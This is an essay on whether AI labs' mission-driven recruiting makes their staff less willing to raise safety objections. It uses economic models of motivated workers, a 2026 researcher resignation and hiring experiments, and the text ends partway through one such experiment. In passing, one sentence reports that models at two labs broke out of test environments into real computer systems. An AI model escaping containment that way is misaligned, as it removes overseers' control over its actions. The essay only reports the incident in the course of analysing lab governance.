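# How mission framing selects AI lab staff and affects their dissent on safety

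## The claim and the terms it uses

The companies that build the most capable AI systems often recruit by appealing to a mission. They tell candidates that advanced AI will transform the world, and that people who care how that turns out should help build it safely. Outsiders depend on those same people to object if a company takes a dangerous step, because few others can see what happens inside. So it matters whether the appeal that attracts staff also makes it harder for them to object later.

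Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a long public statement. He wrote that many of OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, but they were "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quoted his explanation that they believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". On this account, fear of the technology is part of why Anthropic's staff keep building it.

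Coxon is one witness, and he had spent only four months at the company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Two researchers who still worked there, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed some of what he said. Marks also said that companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Commercial pressure would affect companies even if they had no mission.

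The claim behind Coxon's remark has five steps:

1. Labs recruit with a mission to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely.
2. Because of the mission, different people join than would have joined otherwise.
3. Those who join accept more for the mission's sake.
4. Objecting on safety grounds costs them more than it costs other employees.
5. So safety dissent in the labs is weaker than it should be.

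Any of these can be false even if the others are true. The last also assumes that people object less when they have more to lose by objecting, which the first four do not establish.

### Labs, missions and agents

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. "Lab" is now an odd word for some of them, because in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that Nolan put at close to $2 trillion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its legal form. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

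AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In its Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI defines AGI more narrowly as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI first published the Charter in April 2018, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

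The economics paper *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) defines a mission as the attributes of a project that make some people "value its success over and above any monetary income they receive". These attributes can lie in what the organisation does, how it does it or who runs it, so two employers with the same product can have different missions. Mission framing means presenting a job, or a company's work, as service to a purpose people value in this way. For the AI labs, that purpose is building AGI safely or beneficially.

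Economists call the party who wants work done the principal and the party who does it the agent. (The agent here is a person, not the software that AI companies call agents.) The principal cannot fully observe the agent's effort, and the two may want different things. The usual remedy is to pay for results. Besley and Ghatak study another, pairing principals with agents who already want the same outcome, or in their words "selection rather than incentives". A motivated agent is a worker who gains something from the success of the work itself, apart from pay. But they also find that an organisation whose people all share its mission can become conservative and hard to change. This is an early form of the claim about labs, although they had schools and public bureaucracies in mind.

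In a lab, management is the obvious principal and the researchers are the agents, but mission framing complicates this. OpenAI states in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", so an employee who opposes management on safety grounds can fairly reply that she is serving the party the company put first.

### Selection and socialisation

A lab's staff could come to hold unusual beliefs about AI through selection or socialisation. Selection covers differences in who applies, who gets hired and who stays, while socialisation covers changes in people's beliefs and values caused by working at the lab.

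Coxon's own move from OpenAI to Anthropic looks like selection. CTech reported that he moved partly because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously. Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic has cultivated that reputation since its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021. But the contrast he draws between the two workforces could exist either because people who already worried about catastrophe chose Anthropic or because Anthropic taught its staff to worry.

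Marks's remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" is even harder to interpret. Senior staff may have grown more concerned the longer they worked with the models. Selection could equally explain the pattern, if less concerned staff tend to leave or the company promotes the more concerned. A survey of current staff at a single date cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same people from the day they applied, or compare new hires with candidates who turned the company down.

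The difference affects whether a lab could make its staff's beliefs more varied by broadening its hiring. That could work if the lab selects for a belief, but if the belief comes from the work, the new recruits would end up holding it too.

### Goal commitment and lab commitment

"Commitment to the mission" can mean two different attitudes. Goal commitment is caring that AI turns out well, whoever builds it. Lab commitment is the same concern plus the belief that AI will turn out well only if one's own company stays at the front.

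OpenAI's Charter contains elements of both goal commitment and lab commitment. In it, OpenAI says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the outcome. It also promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. These promises express a strong form of goal commitment. The Charter also says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. This leans towards lab commitment, although a company can think it needs to be at the front without thinking that nobody else should be there. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive restates the mission but does not repeat the promise to assist a rival (Altman, 2026). He does expect periods in which OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious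 safety problems before it proceeds.

The two attitudes give an employee different reasons for and against objecting. Suppose she thinks a planned release is unsafe and expects that a public protest would delay it by three months. With goal commitment alone, she weighs a gain in safety against trouble at work. With lab commitment, she also has to consider that the delay would help a competitor she trusts less, and so harm the outcome she joined the company to protect. This concern does not come from her contract, and changing the contract would not remove it. If step 4 of the claim is right, this concern is probably the main reason.

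Lab commitment is also more fragile than commitment to the goal, because it rests on a belief that experience can overturn. Coxon seems to have given up his lab commitment while keeping the goal. He came to think that no company could currently be trusted to build such systems responsibly, and he told Axios that it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead.

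Organisational identification, a separate concept, is the degree to which a person's sense of self depends on belonging to the organisation. Someone can think her employer is the least bad contender to build AGI without feeling attached to it, or be deeply attached to her colleagues without having a view on who should build AGI.

### Safety dissent

Safety dissent is an objection by staff, on safety grounds, to what their company does or plans. Staff may object to a single decision, such as releasing a model before its testing is complete. They may object to the company's methods, such as how it contains models during tests. Containment became a practical concern in 2026, when models at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and got into real computer systems. Staff may also object to the mission itself, questioning whether a private company should be trying to build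 such AI systems at all.

Whether an objection is to a company's mission or only to its methods can depend on how one understands the mission. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, and he was not objecting to any single decision. He worried that a company under pressure to race will have to "cut corners" later. If Anthropic's mission is to make AI go well, he was objecting to getting there first as a method. But to colleagues who think the mission requires getting there first, he was rejecting the mission itself. Colleagues would probably react very differently to these two objections.

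Dissent also differs in form.

| Form | What the employee does |
|---|---|
| Internal voice | Raises the objection with colleagues, managers or the board |
| Public voice | Makes it in the press, on social media or in an open letter |
| Refusal of work | Stays in the job and declines a particular task or project |
| Exit | Leaves the company because of the objection |
| Disclosure to authorities | Takes information to a regulator, a legislature or the police |

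The terms "voice" and "exit" come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that when an organisation deteriorates, its members can leave (exit) or speak up and try to repair it (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives them more opportunity to speak up. Voice is more persuasive when management knows that the speaker could leave. Hirschman also observed that the members who care most about quality may be the first to leave, and the organisation then loses the people most likely to complain. For an AI lab, this would mean that each resignation over safety, however public, leaves somewhat less objection inside.

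Some acts fit his scheme poorly. Refusing work is neither departure nor mere speech. Coxon combined exit with public voice, and he used his departure to urge researchers who remained to "call for different conditions", which is a request for more voice.

### What would make each premise false

The premise about recruitment requires that labs consider the mission when they hire, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do. OpenAI's *Interview guide* lists "alignment with our mission and values" among the things the company looks for, and recommends reading the Charter to prepare. OpenAI (2025) also advises applicants to have a thoughtful answer ready to the question "Why OpenAI?". Anthropic's recruiting page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, describes the mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions" and tells candidates for technical jobs to expect a question about what motivates them. (The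 page uses the term "powerful AI" rather than AGI.) These sources don't show how much the answers affect hiring decisions, and labs inside larger companies, such as Google DeepMind, may recruit differently.

It is much less certain that the mission changes who joins. This would be false if the same people would have come anyway for the salary, the computing power or the colleagues. It would also be false if staff came to differ from their peers only after some years in the job, since that would be socialisation rather than selection. OpenAI's head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, told an audience in 2025 that the mission attracts candidates. In the same talk, as summarised by OpenAI, he also credited the company's culture and the wish to work with "like-minded people", so his remarks do not establish that the mission itself changes who joins.

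"Accept more", in the third premise, could mean accepting worse terms for oneself, such as lower pay or longer hours, or tolerating more danger to other people than one would from a different employer. The second meaning matters here, because financial sacrifice is hard to see in companies that pay this well. The premise would be false if mission-minded staff insisted on the same safeguards as anyone else. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and says that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He may stay because he thinks Anthropic must be first, or because he thinks safety research does the most good there. Only the first reason would involve lab commitment.

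The fourth premise compares committed staff with other staff, so losses that any objector would face do not support it. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep. That cost him money, possibly a great deal, but any employee with the same contract would have borne the same cost. If lost shares, legal threats and damaged careers are all that deter objectors, then committed staff have no more to lose than anyone else and the premise is false.

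Even if the fourth premise is true, the conclusion does not follow directly. Let *p* be the chance that an objection changes a decision, *v* how much the employee cares about the result, and *c* how much she would lose by objecting. She objects when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*. The fourth premise says that commitment raises *c*. But commitment also raises *v*, almost by definition, so a committed employee may object when an indifferent one facing the same loss would stay silent. Commitment makes objections rarer only if it raises *c* by more than it raises *p* × *v*. Lab commitment makes that more likely, because an employee who has it believes that objecting, as well as staying silent, could harm the goal.

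A similar theory in social psychology is the normative conflict model, which Dominic Packer proposed in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008). It separates dissent, which challenges a group's norms in order to change them, from disengagement, which is withdrawal from the group. It predicts that strongly identified members will challenge a norm when it conflicts with another standard they consider important. Four studies in Packer and Chasteen's *Loyal Deviance* (2010) support the idea that such members dissent when they think a norm harms the group. *Loyal rebels?* (2017) applies the model to workplaces, where it implies that identification is associated with conformity when people see little wrong with prevailing practice, and with dissent when they see a lot wrong. The model fits labs imperfectly because it concerns attachment to a group and harm to that group, whereas a reckless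 AI company mostly endangers people outside it. An employee with lab commitment may well think that slowing down would hurt the group.

A reasonable standard for "weaker than it should be" is what staff would say, given what they know, if they had nothing to lose by saying it. The fifth premise is false if staff already voice their private objections openly, and early enough to affect decisions. There is some evidence that they do. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from frontier labs since 2023. Among them is a letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,100 employees (more than 1,300, by Nolan's figure) asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. However, Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it, so a junior researcher probably risked little by adding a name, and the letter didn't oppose any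 particular plan of the signatories' employers. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers may sound more measured in public than they do in private. If he is right, some objections are still going unvoiced in public, and a count of resignations and signatures will miss them.

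## Why organisations hire people who share their mission

Besley and Ghatak use a model in their 2005 paper to show that even an employer with purely financial interests can profit from hiring people who believe in its mission, because believers will do the same work for a smaller reward. The model also implies that staff who care about a mission make it expensive for their leaders to abandon it, which counts against the claim about AI labs.

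### How a shared mission substitutes for pay

An employer needs one worker to carry out a project that will either succeed or fail. The worker chooses her effort, *e*, which is also the probability that the project succeeds. Effort lowers her payoff by *e*²/2, so each additional bit of effort is harder than the last. The employer sees the result but not the effort, so it offers a fixed wage plus a bonus, *b*, that it pays only if the project succeeds.

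Success is worth π to the employer. It is also worth θ to the worker, on top of any pay, and θ is larger when she shares the employer's mission. Failure is worth nothing to either. The worker has no savings, so the employer cannot fine her for failing, and it must always pay her at least a minimum wage, which is zero in the examples here.

The worker expects to gain *e*(*b* + θ) − *e*²/2. She does best by raising her effort until the benefit of a little more, *b* + θ, equals the cost of a little more, which is *e*. So

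*e* = *b* + θ

A dollar of bonus and a dollar's worth of caring about the mission have the same effect on effort.

The employer keeps π − *b* if the project succeeds, so it expects (π − *b*)(*b* + θ). A larger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer less of it. If the worker has no better job to go to, and π is greater than θ, the best bonus is

*b* = (π − θ)/2

Effort is then (π + θ)/2, and the employer's expected payoff is (π + θ)²/4. If the worker values success more than the employer does, the employer does best by paying no bonus and relying entirely on the worker's motivation.

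Suppose π is 0.6. A worker who shares the mission, with θ at 0.3, gets a bonus of 0.15 and puts in effort of 0.45. A mismatched worker, with θ at 0.1, gets a larger bonus, 0.25, but puts in less effort, 0.35. The employer expects a payoff of 0.2025 from the matched worker and 0.1225 from the mismatched one. Even the matched worker puts in only half the effort, 0.9, that would be best for the two of them together if the employer could observe effort and pay for it directly.

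In the model, a larger bonus would make either worker try harder. Someone comparing organisations like these might still conclude that bonuses put people off, because the ones paying larger bonuses get less effort. Employers need those larger bonuses where the match is poor. Besley and Ghatak think this explains why for-profit hospitals in the US rely more on performance bonuses for their managers, relative to salary, than nonprofit hospitals do. It may, although nonprofit hospitals could also avoid bonuses because good care is hard to measure.

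Hard-to-measure work is itself a reason to hire people who share the mission. In *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, Ghatak (2026) splits the worker's effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it cannot. If the two tasks do not compete for her energy, she puts *b* + θ into the measured task and θ into the other. With the values of θ used above, the matched worker puts 0.3 into the unmeasured task and the mismatched worker 0.1, and a larger bonus changes neither amount. If the tasks do compete, a larger bonus reduces effort on the unmeasured one.

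Much of the safety work in an AI lab probably fits this description. It is easier for a manager to count the benchmarks on which a new model improves than the dangers a careful tester has ruled out. So a lab that is sincere about safety has a good reason to recruit people who care about it, whether or not it also wants a loyal workforce.

### Why like-minded employers and workers pair up

Suppose two employers have different missions, and each has hired the worker who prefers the other's. Using the same numbers, each employer expects a payoff of 0.1225 and each worker 0.061. If one employer instead paired up with the worker who shares its mission, the employer would expect 0.2025 and the worker 0.101. Both would gain, so the original arrangement would not last.

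Employers still hire workers who share their mission when they have to compete for them. If two employers each had the worker who suited the other better, the first might not want to swap because the second's worker was more expensive. But the second would then be paying more for a worker who suited it less, so it would want to swap. Besley and Ghatak prove that the only stable outcome is for every employer to hire workers of its own type.

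In this account, a like-minded workforce results from employers and workers each taking the best deal available, without anyone setting out to build one. The account treats frictionless matching as an ideal case, and in practice search costs and incomplete information hinder it.

They also regard the sorting as a good thing. If a government made all schools teach one compromise curriculum, every teacher would be somewhat dissatisfied, whereas schools with distinct missions could each attract teachers who believed in theirs. At AI labs, the same sorting would raise effort within each company, but it would also leave employees with fewer colleagues who see things differently.

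### High pay and the mission discount

The high pay at frontier labs is consistent with the idea that a mission substitutes for money. The bonus of (π − θ)/2 applies only when the worker has no good alternative, and a leading AI researcher has several.

Let *u* be the value to her of the best outside offer, after allowing for the effort it would require. Since she sets *e* at *b* + θ, her gain from the present job is (*b* + θ)²/2. If *u* is more than she would otherwise get, the employer has to raise the bonus until her gain equals *u*. That gives

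*b* = √(2*u*) − θ

If *u* is 0.18, √(2*u*) is 0.6. A worker who didn't care about the mission would then need a bonus of 0.6, the employer's entire gain from success. The mismatched worker needs 0.5 and the matched worker 0.3. All three would put in effort of 0.6, so the mission no longer increases effort, but it reduces the bonus the employer has to pay for it. The employer expects to gain 0.18 from the matched worker and 0.06 from the mismatched one. In Ghatak's phrase, the bonus "taxes away" what the worker gains from the mission.

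The matched worker now earns twice the bonus she would have earned without the outside offer, yet she still accepts a discount of 0.3. High pay can therefore occur alongside a strong mission effect. To detect the discount, outsiders would need to compare lab employees' pay with the best offers they turned down, which outsiders rarely see.

Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that such wage discounts exist. According to IZA World of Labor's *Are workers motivated by the greater good?*, some workers will give up part of their pay to contribute to a social cause they share. Ghatak cites a 2021 study by Johnston and Johnston in which people accepted lower wages to work in mission-driven organisations but reported higher job satisfaction. Neither source shows whether AI researchers accept a discount, or how large it is. The next section covers experiments that vary how employers describe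 a job, which test the effect of a mission more directly.

The discount also depends on who makes the competing offer. A researcher who leaves for a bank gives up the mission, so the lab can pay less than the bank. If the offer comes from another lab whose mission she values just as much, *u* already includes that value, and the first lab gets no discount relative to its rival.

*Sorting with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2006) models a market in which all teachers are committed enough to work without a bonus, but good teachers are scarce. The strong schools do not have places for all the good teachers, but too few are left for every weaker school to hire one, so the weaker schools compete for them by offering bonuses. If good teachers do not much mind which pupils they teach, the strong schools have to pay bonuses too. Very committed people can therefore become well paid when several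 employers want them, and AI researchers are probably in that position.

This affects the fourth step of the claim, that committed staff lose more by objecting. When an outside offer sets the worker's pay, she is exactly as well off leaving as staying, whether or not she shares the mission. Without a good offer, the matched worker in the example would lose 0.101 if dismissed, and the mismatched worker 0.061. So in this model, commitment increases the loss from dismissal only for people with poor alternatives. For sought-after researchers, the extra loss would have to come from something outside the model, such as concern about what the lab will do after they leave.

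### When the employer changes the mission

Now suppose the employer has hired its matched worker and wants to change its mission. The new mission would raise the value of success to the employer from 0.6 to 0.65, perhaps by opening a more profitable market. But the worker likes it less, so θ falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The employer raises the bonus from 0.15 to 0.225 to compensate, but effort still falls from 0.45 to 0.425, and the employer's payoff drops from 0.2025 to 0.1806.

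The payoff is (π + θ)²/4, so a change is worth making only if the employer gains more from it than the worker loses. This change is not worth making, because it lowers π + θ from 0.9 to 0.85.

The same test applies if the worker has a strong outside offer, but with the change the employer then loses money rather than effort. With *u* at 0.18, the employer has to raise her bonus from 0.3 to 0.4 to keep her, and its payoff falls from 0.18 to 0.15. This is a loss of about 17 percent, compared with 11 percent when the worker had nowhere else to go. Staff whom other employers want may therefore be better able to restrain their leaders.

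Besley and Ghatak use this result to explain why public bureaucracies resist innovation. A firm whose leaders and staff cared only about money would adopt any change that raised π. Some such resistance might be welcome in an AI lab because it could discourage mission drift, an organisation's gradual move away from its original purpose, usually under financial pressure. Leaders who expect drift to demoralise their staff have a reason to avoid it.

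Staff can influence leaders' plans without objecting aloud if leaders anticipate their reaction. So when staff at a lab are quiet, they may be afraid or have persuaded themselves to agree, or their leaders may have already dropped the plans they would have opposed. Counting objections does not show whether leaders have dropped such plans or staff are holding back.

However, the restraint applies to any change that staff dislike, including a change towards caution. If a company paused development to deal with a safety problem, people with lab commitment might lose heart, and the company would then lose effort or money in the same way. Whether like-minded staff make a lab safer therefore depends on what they agree about.

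### When the restraint fails

The strength of the worker's motivation limits this restraint. In the example, θ cannot fall by more than 0.3, so the employer will make any change worth more than 0.3 to it, even if the worker stops caring about the project entirely. At a company as valuable as Anthropic, some changes could be worth far more than the company would lose from any drop in staff enthusiasm.

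Smaller changes can also become profitable if staff do not react as the model assumes. The table shows the employer's payoff for the same change, from π = 0.6 to π = 0.65, when the worker has no good outside offer.

| What happens | Employer's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The mission stays the same | 0.2025 |
| The mission changes and staff notice | 0.1806 |
| The mission changes and staff do not notice | 0.2250 |
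| The mission changes and the employer replaces staff with people who like the new one | 0.2256 |
| The mission changes and staff see it as the same mission | 0.2256 |

**Staff do not notice.** A worker who believes the old mission still holds continues to work at 0.45 for a bonus of 0.15, and the employer keeps the whole gain. Besley and Ghatak describe an extreme case of this problem, in which a contract cannot specify the mission and the employer chooses the one it likes best after hiring. If a contract can specify the mission, the employer may do better by compromising. In their example, about how religious a school's curriculum should be, the employer's best choice is exactly halfway between its own ideal and the teacher's.

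Most missions are too vague to write into an employment contract, so organisations look for other ways to commit themselves to their mission. The authors mention nonprofit status, boards of trustees that safeguard the mission, and the promotion of insiders. These measures do not always work. Ghatak cites evidence that nonprofit hospitals in California shifted towards more profitable patients after a reform of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

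Staff may also see what their leaders do without being able to tell whether it betrays the mission. Ghatak calls this the mission integrity problem. Suppose a lab can release a model now for a profit of 10, or delay it for more testing and make 6. If the model is risky, the delay also brings society a benefit of 8, for a total of 14, so the lab should delay. If the model is safe, the benefit is only 2, for a total of 8, so the lab should release it. Only the manager knows whether the model is risky. A manager who cares only about profit will always release and say the model was safe, while one who cares only about the benefit to society will always delay and say it was risky. People who see only the decision cannot prove that it was wrong in either case.

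Besley and Ghatak solve this problem by selecting managers who care about the mission, which leaves staff relying on those managers' character. In a lab, the researchers who run the safety tests know much more than the onlookers in this example. Their colleagues in other departments may not, and the restraint depends on everyone's effort.

An employer that changes its mission may replace its staff. Besley and Ghatak expect an agency to become less productive after politicians change its mission, and to recover as people who like the new one join. They quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who suggested that one way to change an organisation is to have it recruit professionals whose values suit the reformers. In the example, the employer loses about 0.022 in each period with demoralised staff and gains about 0.023 in each period after replacing them. A patient employer that can replace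 its workforce quickly will therefore go ahead with the change.

A fast-growing company doesn't have to dismiss anyone when it changes its mission, because new recruits will soon outnumber the people who joined for the old one. Resignations speed this up. If the people who care most leave first, as Hirschman thought they might, the average θ for the old mission falls and the next change meets less resistance.

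**Staff reinterpret the mission.** If they come to believe that the new course serves the old purpose, θ stays at 0.3 and the employer gains as much as if it had replaced them, without having to recruit. This seems the most likely failure in an AI lab, because "making AI go well" fits very different strategies. An employee with lab commitment can believe that a faster release serves the mission. If so, goal commitment restrains leaders more reliably than lab commitment does.

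Employees can also disagree about whether a mission has changed, depending on which parts of its wording mattered to them. Altman's restatement of OpenAI's mission omits the Charter's promise to assist a rival. An employee who joined because of that promise would see the omission as a change of mission, while one who considered the promise a detail would not.

### Public service motivation

Scholars of public administration developed a similar idea. In *The Motivational Bases of Public Service* (1990), James Perry and Lois Wise proposed that some people are disposed to respond to "motives grounded primarily or uniquely in public institutions and organizations". They called this disposition public service motivation. The motives can be rational, such as the excitement of helping to make policy; normative, such as a sense of duty; or emotional.

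Wright and Grant (2010), in *Unanswered Questions about Public Service Motivation*, set out two predictions. People with more public service motivation should be more likely to work in government, and they should perform better and be more satisfied there. Surveys in many occupations and several countries support part of the first prediction, because public employees score higher on this motivation than private ones. But Wright and Grant note that these surveys cannot separate selection from socialisation, because almost all of them questioned people who already had their jobs.

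They also cite studies in which highly motivated public employees were less satisfied than others, and more likely to leave, because they felt unable to do any good at work. Besley and Ghatak's matched worker would react the same way if her employer abandoned the mission.

Public service motivation is broader than θ, which measures how much a worker values success at one employer. Someone strongly motivated to serve the public might work on AI at a lab, a university or a government regulator, so the concept is closer to goal commitment than to lab commitment. It may help explain why people choose to work on AI safety, but it does little to explain why they would think one company had to win.

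### Why an employer might prefer staff who disagree with it

Both theories suggest that an organisation does best with people who share its goals. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that public agencies should often hire people whose goals differ from the agency's.

In his model, an official has to find out the truth about a case, such as whether a patient needs surgery or whether a taxpayer has cheated. The agency wants accurate decisions, but investigating is hard work that it cannot observe. The official's willingness to do that work depends partly on how she feels about the client. A patient wants surgery only if he needs it, so he benefits from an accurate diagnosis, and a doctor who cares about him more than the hospital does will work harder to get it right.

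The reasoning is reversed for tax inspectors. Suppose an honest taxpayer gains 1 when the inspector correctly clears him, and a cheat loses 2 when the inspector correctly catches him. If the two are equally common, taxpayers as a group lose from accuracy. A sympathetic inspector would therefore investigate less, so the agency should hire someone somewhat hostile. Complaints strengthen this effect, because clients report mistakes that harm them but not mistakes in their favour, and so gain from careless officials. The 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* uses this reasoning to explain why police officers tend to be suspicious of the people they deal with and social workers tend to be sympathetic.

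The argument gives moderate leaders of an AI lab a reason to hire safety researchers who are more alarmed than they are. Such people will search harder for dangerous behaviour in a model, and the leaders can still overrule them. A lab that hired this way, rather than for agreement, would be choosing to hear more objections from its safety staff than its leaders agreed with. This would be of little use, though, unless the leaders were willing to check what the researchers found.

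The draft also considers what happens when applicants know their own motives but the agency does not. If pay is modest and people's attitudes vary widely, the job attracts both the people the agency most wants and those it least wants. If an agency wants officials who care about their clients, the most caring apply because they would do more for clients than whoever might otherwise get the job. The least caring apply because they can take the pay and make little effort without feeling bad. People in between stay away because they would not work hard and would regret letting clients down.

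Higher pay does not necessarily help, because it can attract more people who are in it for the money. If pay is high enough, everybody applies, and the agency ends up with a random sample of the workforce. This is a problem for the second step of the claim, that the mission changes who joins, because many people would apply at AI lab salaries whatever the mission was. Any selection by mission would then have to happen in the interviews, or when candidates choose between several good offers.

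Applicants in Prendergast's model care about clients whether or not they get the job, while Besley and Ghatak's workers gain θ only from a project they take part in. The draft illustrates the difference with a pacifist in wartime. A pacifist who cares only about how many people die might enlist, because he would kill fewer people than the soldier who would otherwise take his place. One who cares about his own part in the killing will stay out of the army.

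A researcher who fears AGI but joins a lab because someone less careful would otherwise have the job is reasoning like the pacifist who enlists. The same reasoning discourages her from leaving, because no outside offer would compensate her for what her replacement might do. Besley and Ghatak's model leaves out this kind of deterrent, which would be stronger for people who care about the outcome. But it depends on her belief that her replacement would be less careful, which could be wrong.

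### What the model leaves out

Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can see how much each worker cares. Ghatak lists hidden motivation as an open problem and notes that screening applicants is especially hard when the employer cannot observe their ability either. Misjudging a worker's motivation lowers the employer's payoff. If the employer in the example took the mismatched worker for a matched one and offered her a bonus of 0.15, her effort would be only 0.25 and the employer's payoff would be 0.1125.

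Workers also have reason to misrepresent their motives when employers can't observe them. A matched worker who is sure of getting the job should conceal her enthusiasm, because the employer would then offer her 0.25 instead of 0.15. When many people want the same job and the interviewer asks about motivation, every candidate has reason to exaggerate it. Labs are mostly in this second situation, so the commitment candidates express is weak evidence of what they will do later.

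The model also assumes that motives are fixed. Wright and Grant describe a study by Mortimer and Lorence that followed 512 college students for ten years after their final year. Students who put more weight on working with people and being useful to society were more likely to end up in jobs of that kind, and the jobs did not significantly change how much they valued these things. That favours selection over socialisation, but people's earlier values explained less than a quarter of the variation in their later ones, so their values had changed a good deal for other reasons.

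In later work the two economists dropped the assumption. In *The Evolution of Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak, 2017), existing staff socialise new ones, so an organisation's incentives and its workers' motives develop together. A 2025 model with Xu, which Ghatak summarises, goes further and assumes that every recruit arrives selfish and that motivated colleagues convert some of them. The firm tends to end up with either nearly all of its staff motivated or almost none. Keeping the mission permanently benefits the firm if the motivated share starts above a certain threshold, but not if it starts below. An impatient firm may give up a mission that would have benefited it in the end.

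If labs work like this, a founding group's convictions and the restraint on leaders could both outlast the founders. The same process could also spread a belief that the company must come first. Either way, the firm in the model keeps its mission because the mission is profitable. Similarly, in Cabrales and Hauk's model, where workers want meaning as well as income, firms invest in purpose only as far as it raises profits.

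Nobody in Besley and Ghatak's model can speak, which is its most serious omission for the claim about dissent. Staff who dislike a decision can work less, require more pay or leave, but they cannot tell the employer about a danger it has overlooked or persuade it that it has misunderstood the mission. The model also assumes that the employer already knows exactly how much staff will mind a decision. Real leaders often misjudge this, and may find out only if somebody tells them. Working out whether like-minded staff would tell them requires a model in which leaders and the people who carry out their decisions can disagree about what is best.

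## Evidence from outside AI on whom missions attract

The claim's second premise is that recruiting with a mission changes who ends up working at AI labs. Economists have tested similar ideas on other employers by advertising the same job in different ways and comparing the people who respond. A mission could change who applies, reduce the pay they will accept, or make them work harder once hired. In Besley and Ghatak's model, all three effects come from how much a worker values success, but in practice they can occur separately. The effect on who applies bears most directly on the premise.

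### Who applies

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, created their own firm, hired workers and collected data on more than 1,100 job seekers. Advertising the work as socially oriented increased the number of applicants by 25 percent, about as much as a 36 percent increase in wages would. So at least a fifth of the people who answered the social advert would not have answered an ordinary one (25 in every 125, or more if the social message put anyone off). The workers the social advert attracted were more productive and did higher-quality work. They also valued their free time more highly, perhaps because they needed the job less.

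This is good evidence that a mission can change who applies. It is weaker evidence that a mission attracts people who care more about others, since better workers may have had other reasons to prefer such a firm.

An experiment in Zambia compared the appeal of a mission with that of a career. In 2010 the government was recruiting community health assistants, a new job that involved visiting households in remote areas and referring people to clinics. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, randomly split 48 districts in half. Recruitment posters in one half carried the line "Want to serve your community?", while those in the other half advertised the chance to "boost your career" and move up to jobs such as nursing.

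The researchers assessed the 1,585 applicants who came for interviews. The career posters attracted people with better exam results, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. These applicants were also more ambitious, with 25 percent hoping to reach a higher-ranked health job, compared with 19 percent of those who saw the community posters. They scored slightly lower on prosociality, the inclination to help others, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.24). The researchers measured prosociality by asking whether applicants expected to stay in the community and how far they identified with it.

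The posters changed who applied, though the change was clearer in ability and ambition than in concern for others. Every district had either community posters or career posters. Without a neutral version for comparison, it is impossible to know which of the two caused the difference in applicants.

The most able applicants were highly prosocial, and about equally so under both posters. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that able people usually have better-paid alternatives, so they would apply for a modest health job only if they cared about the work. The local panels that chose the recruits put most weight on skills, so the people they hired in the career districts were more able than those hired elsewhere, and no less prosocial.

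Everyone hired then received the same information about promotion and trained together for a year, so later differences in performance should reflect the kind of people each poster had attracted. Recruits from the career districts made 29 percent more household visits than recruits from the districts where the poster appealed to the mission. In the areas the career recruits served, 30 percent more women gave birth at the health centre, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25 percent lower.

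The Zambian experiment also shows that a survey of existing staff can easily miss selection. When the recruits arrived for training, the researchers gave each of them 50 beans to divide among the possible benefits of the job. Those from the career districts put 38 percent more weight on career opportunities. Twenty-two months later, that difference had disappeared, because recruits from the community districts had come to put more weight on their careers and less on serving the community. A survey taken only then would have found no sign that the posters had attracted different people, although the two groups still performed differently.

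### Whether high pay puts off motivated applicants

Labs combine a mission with very high pay, and high pay might attract people who don't care about the mission or put off people who do. Experiments in Mexico and Uganda reached different conclusions about this.

In 2011 Mexico's federal government was hiring agents to find out what public services some of its poorest municipalities lacked. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied the recruitment drive, which randomly assigned each of 106 sites to advertise a salary of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. The higher salary attracted people who had earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an intelligence test. They also scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about public service motivation. The higher salary drew 26 percent more applicants, though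 that could have been chance. Of the people selected at the lower salary, 43 percent took the job, and the higher salary raised that share by 15 percentage points.

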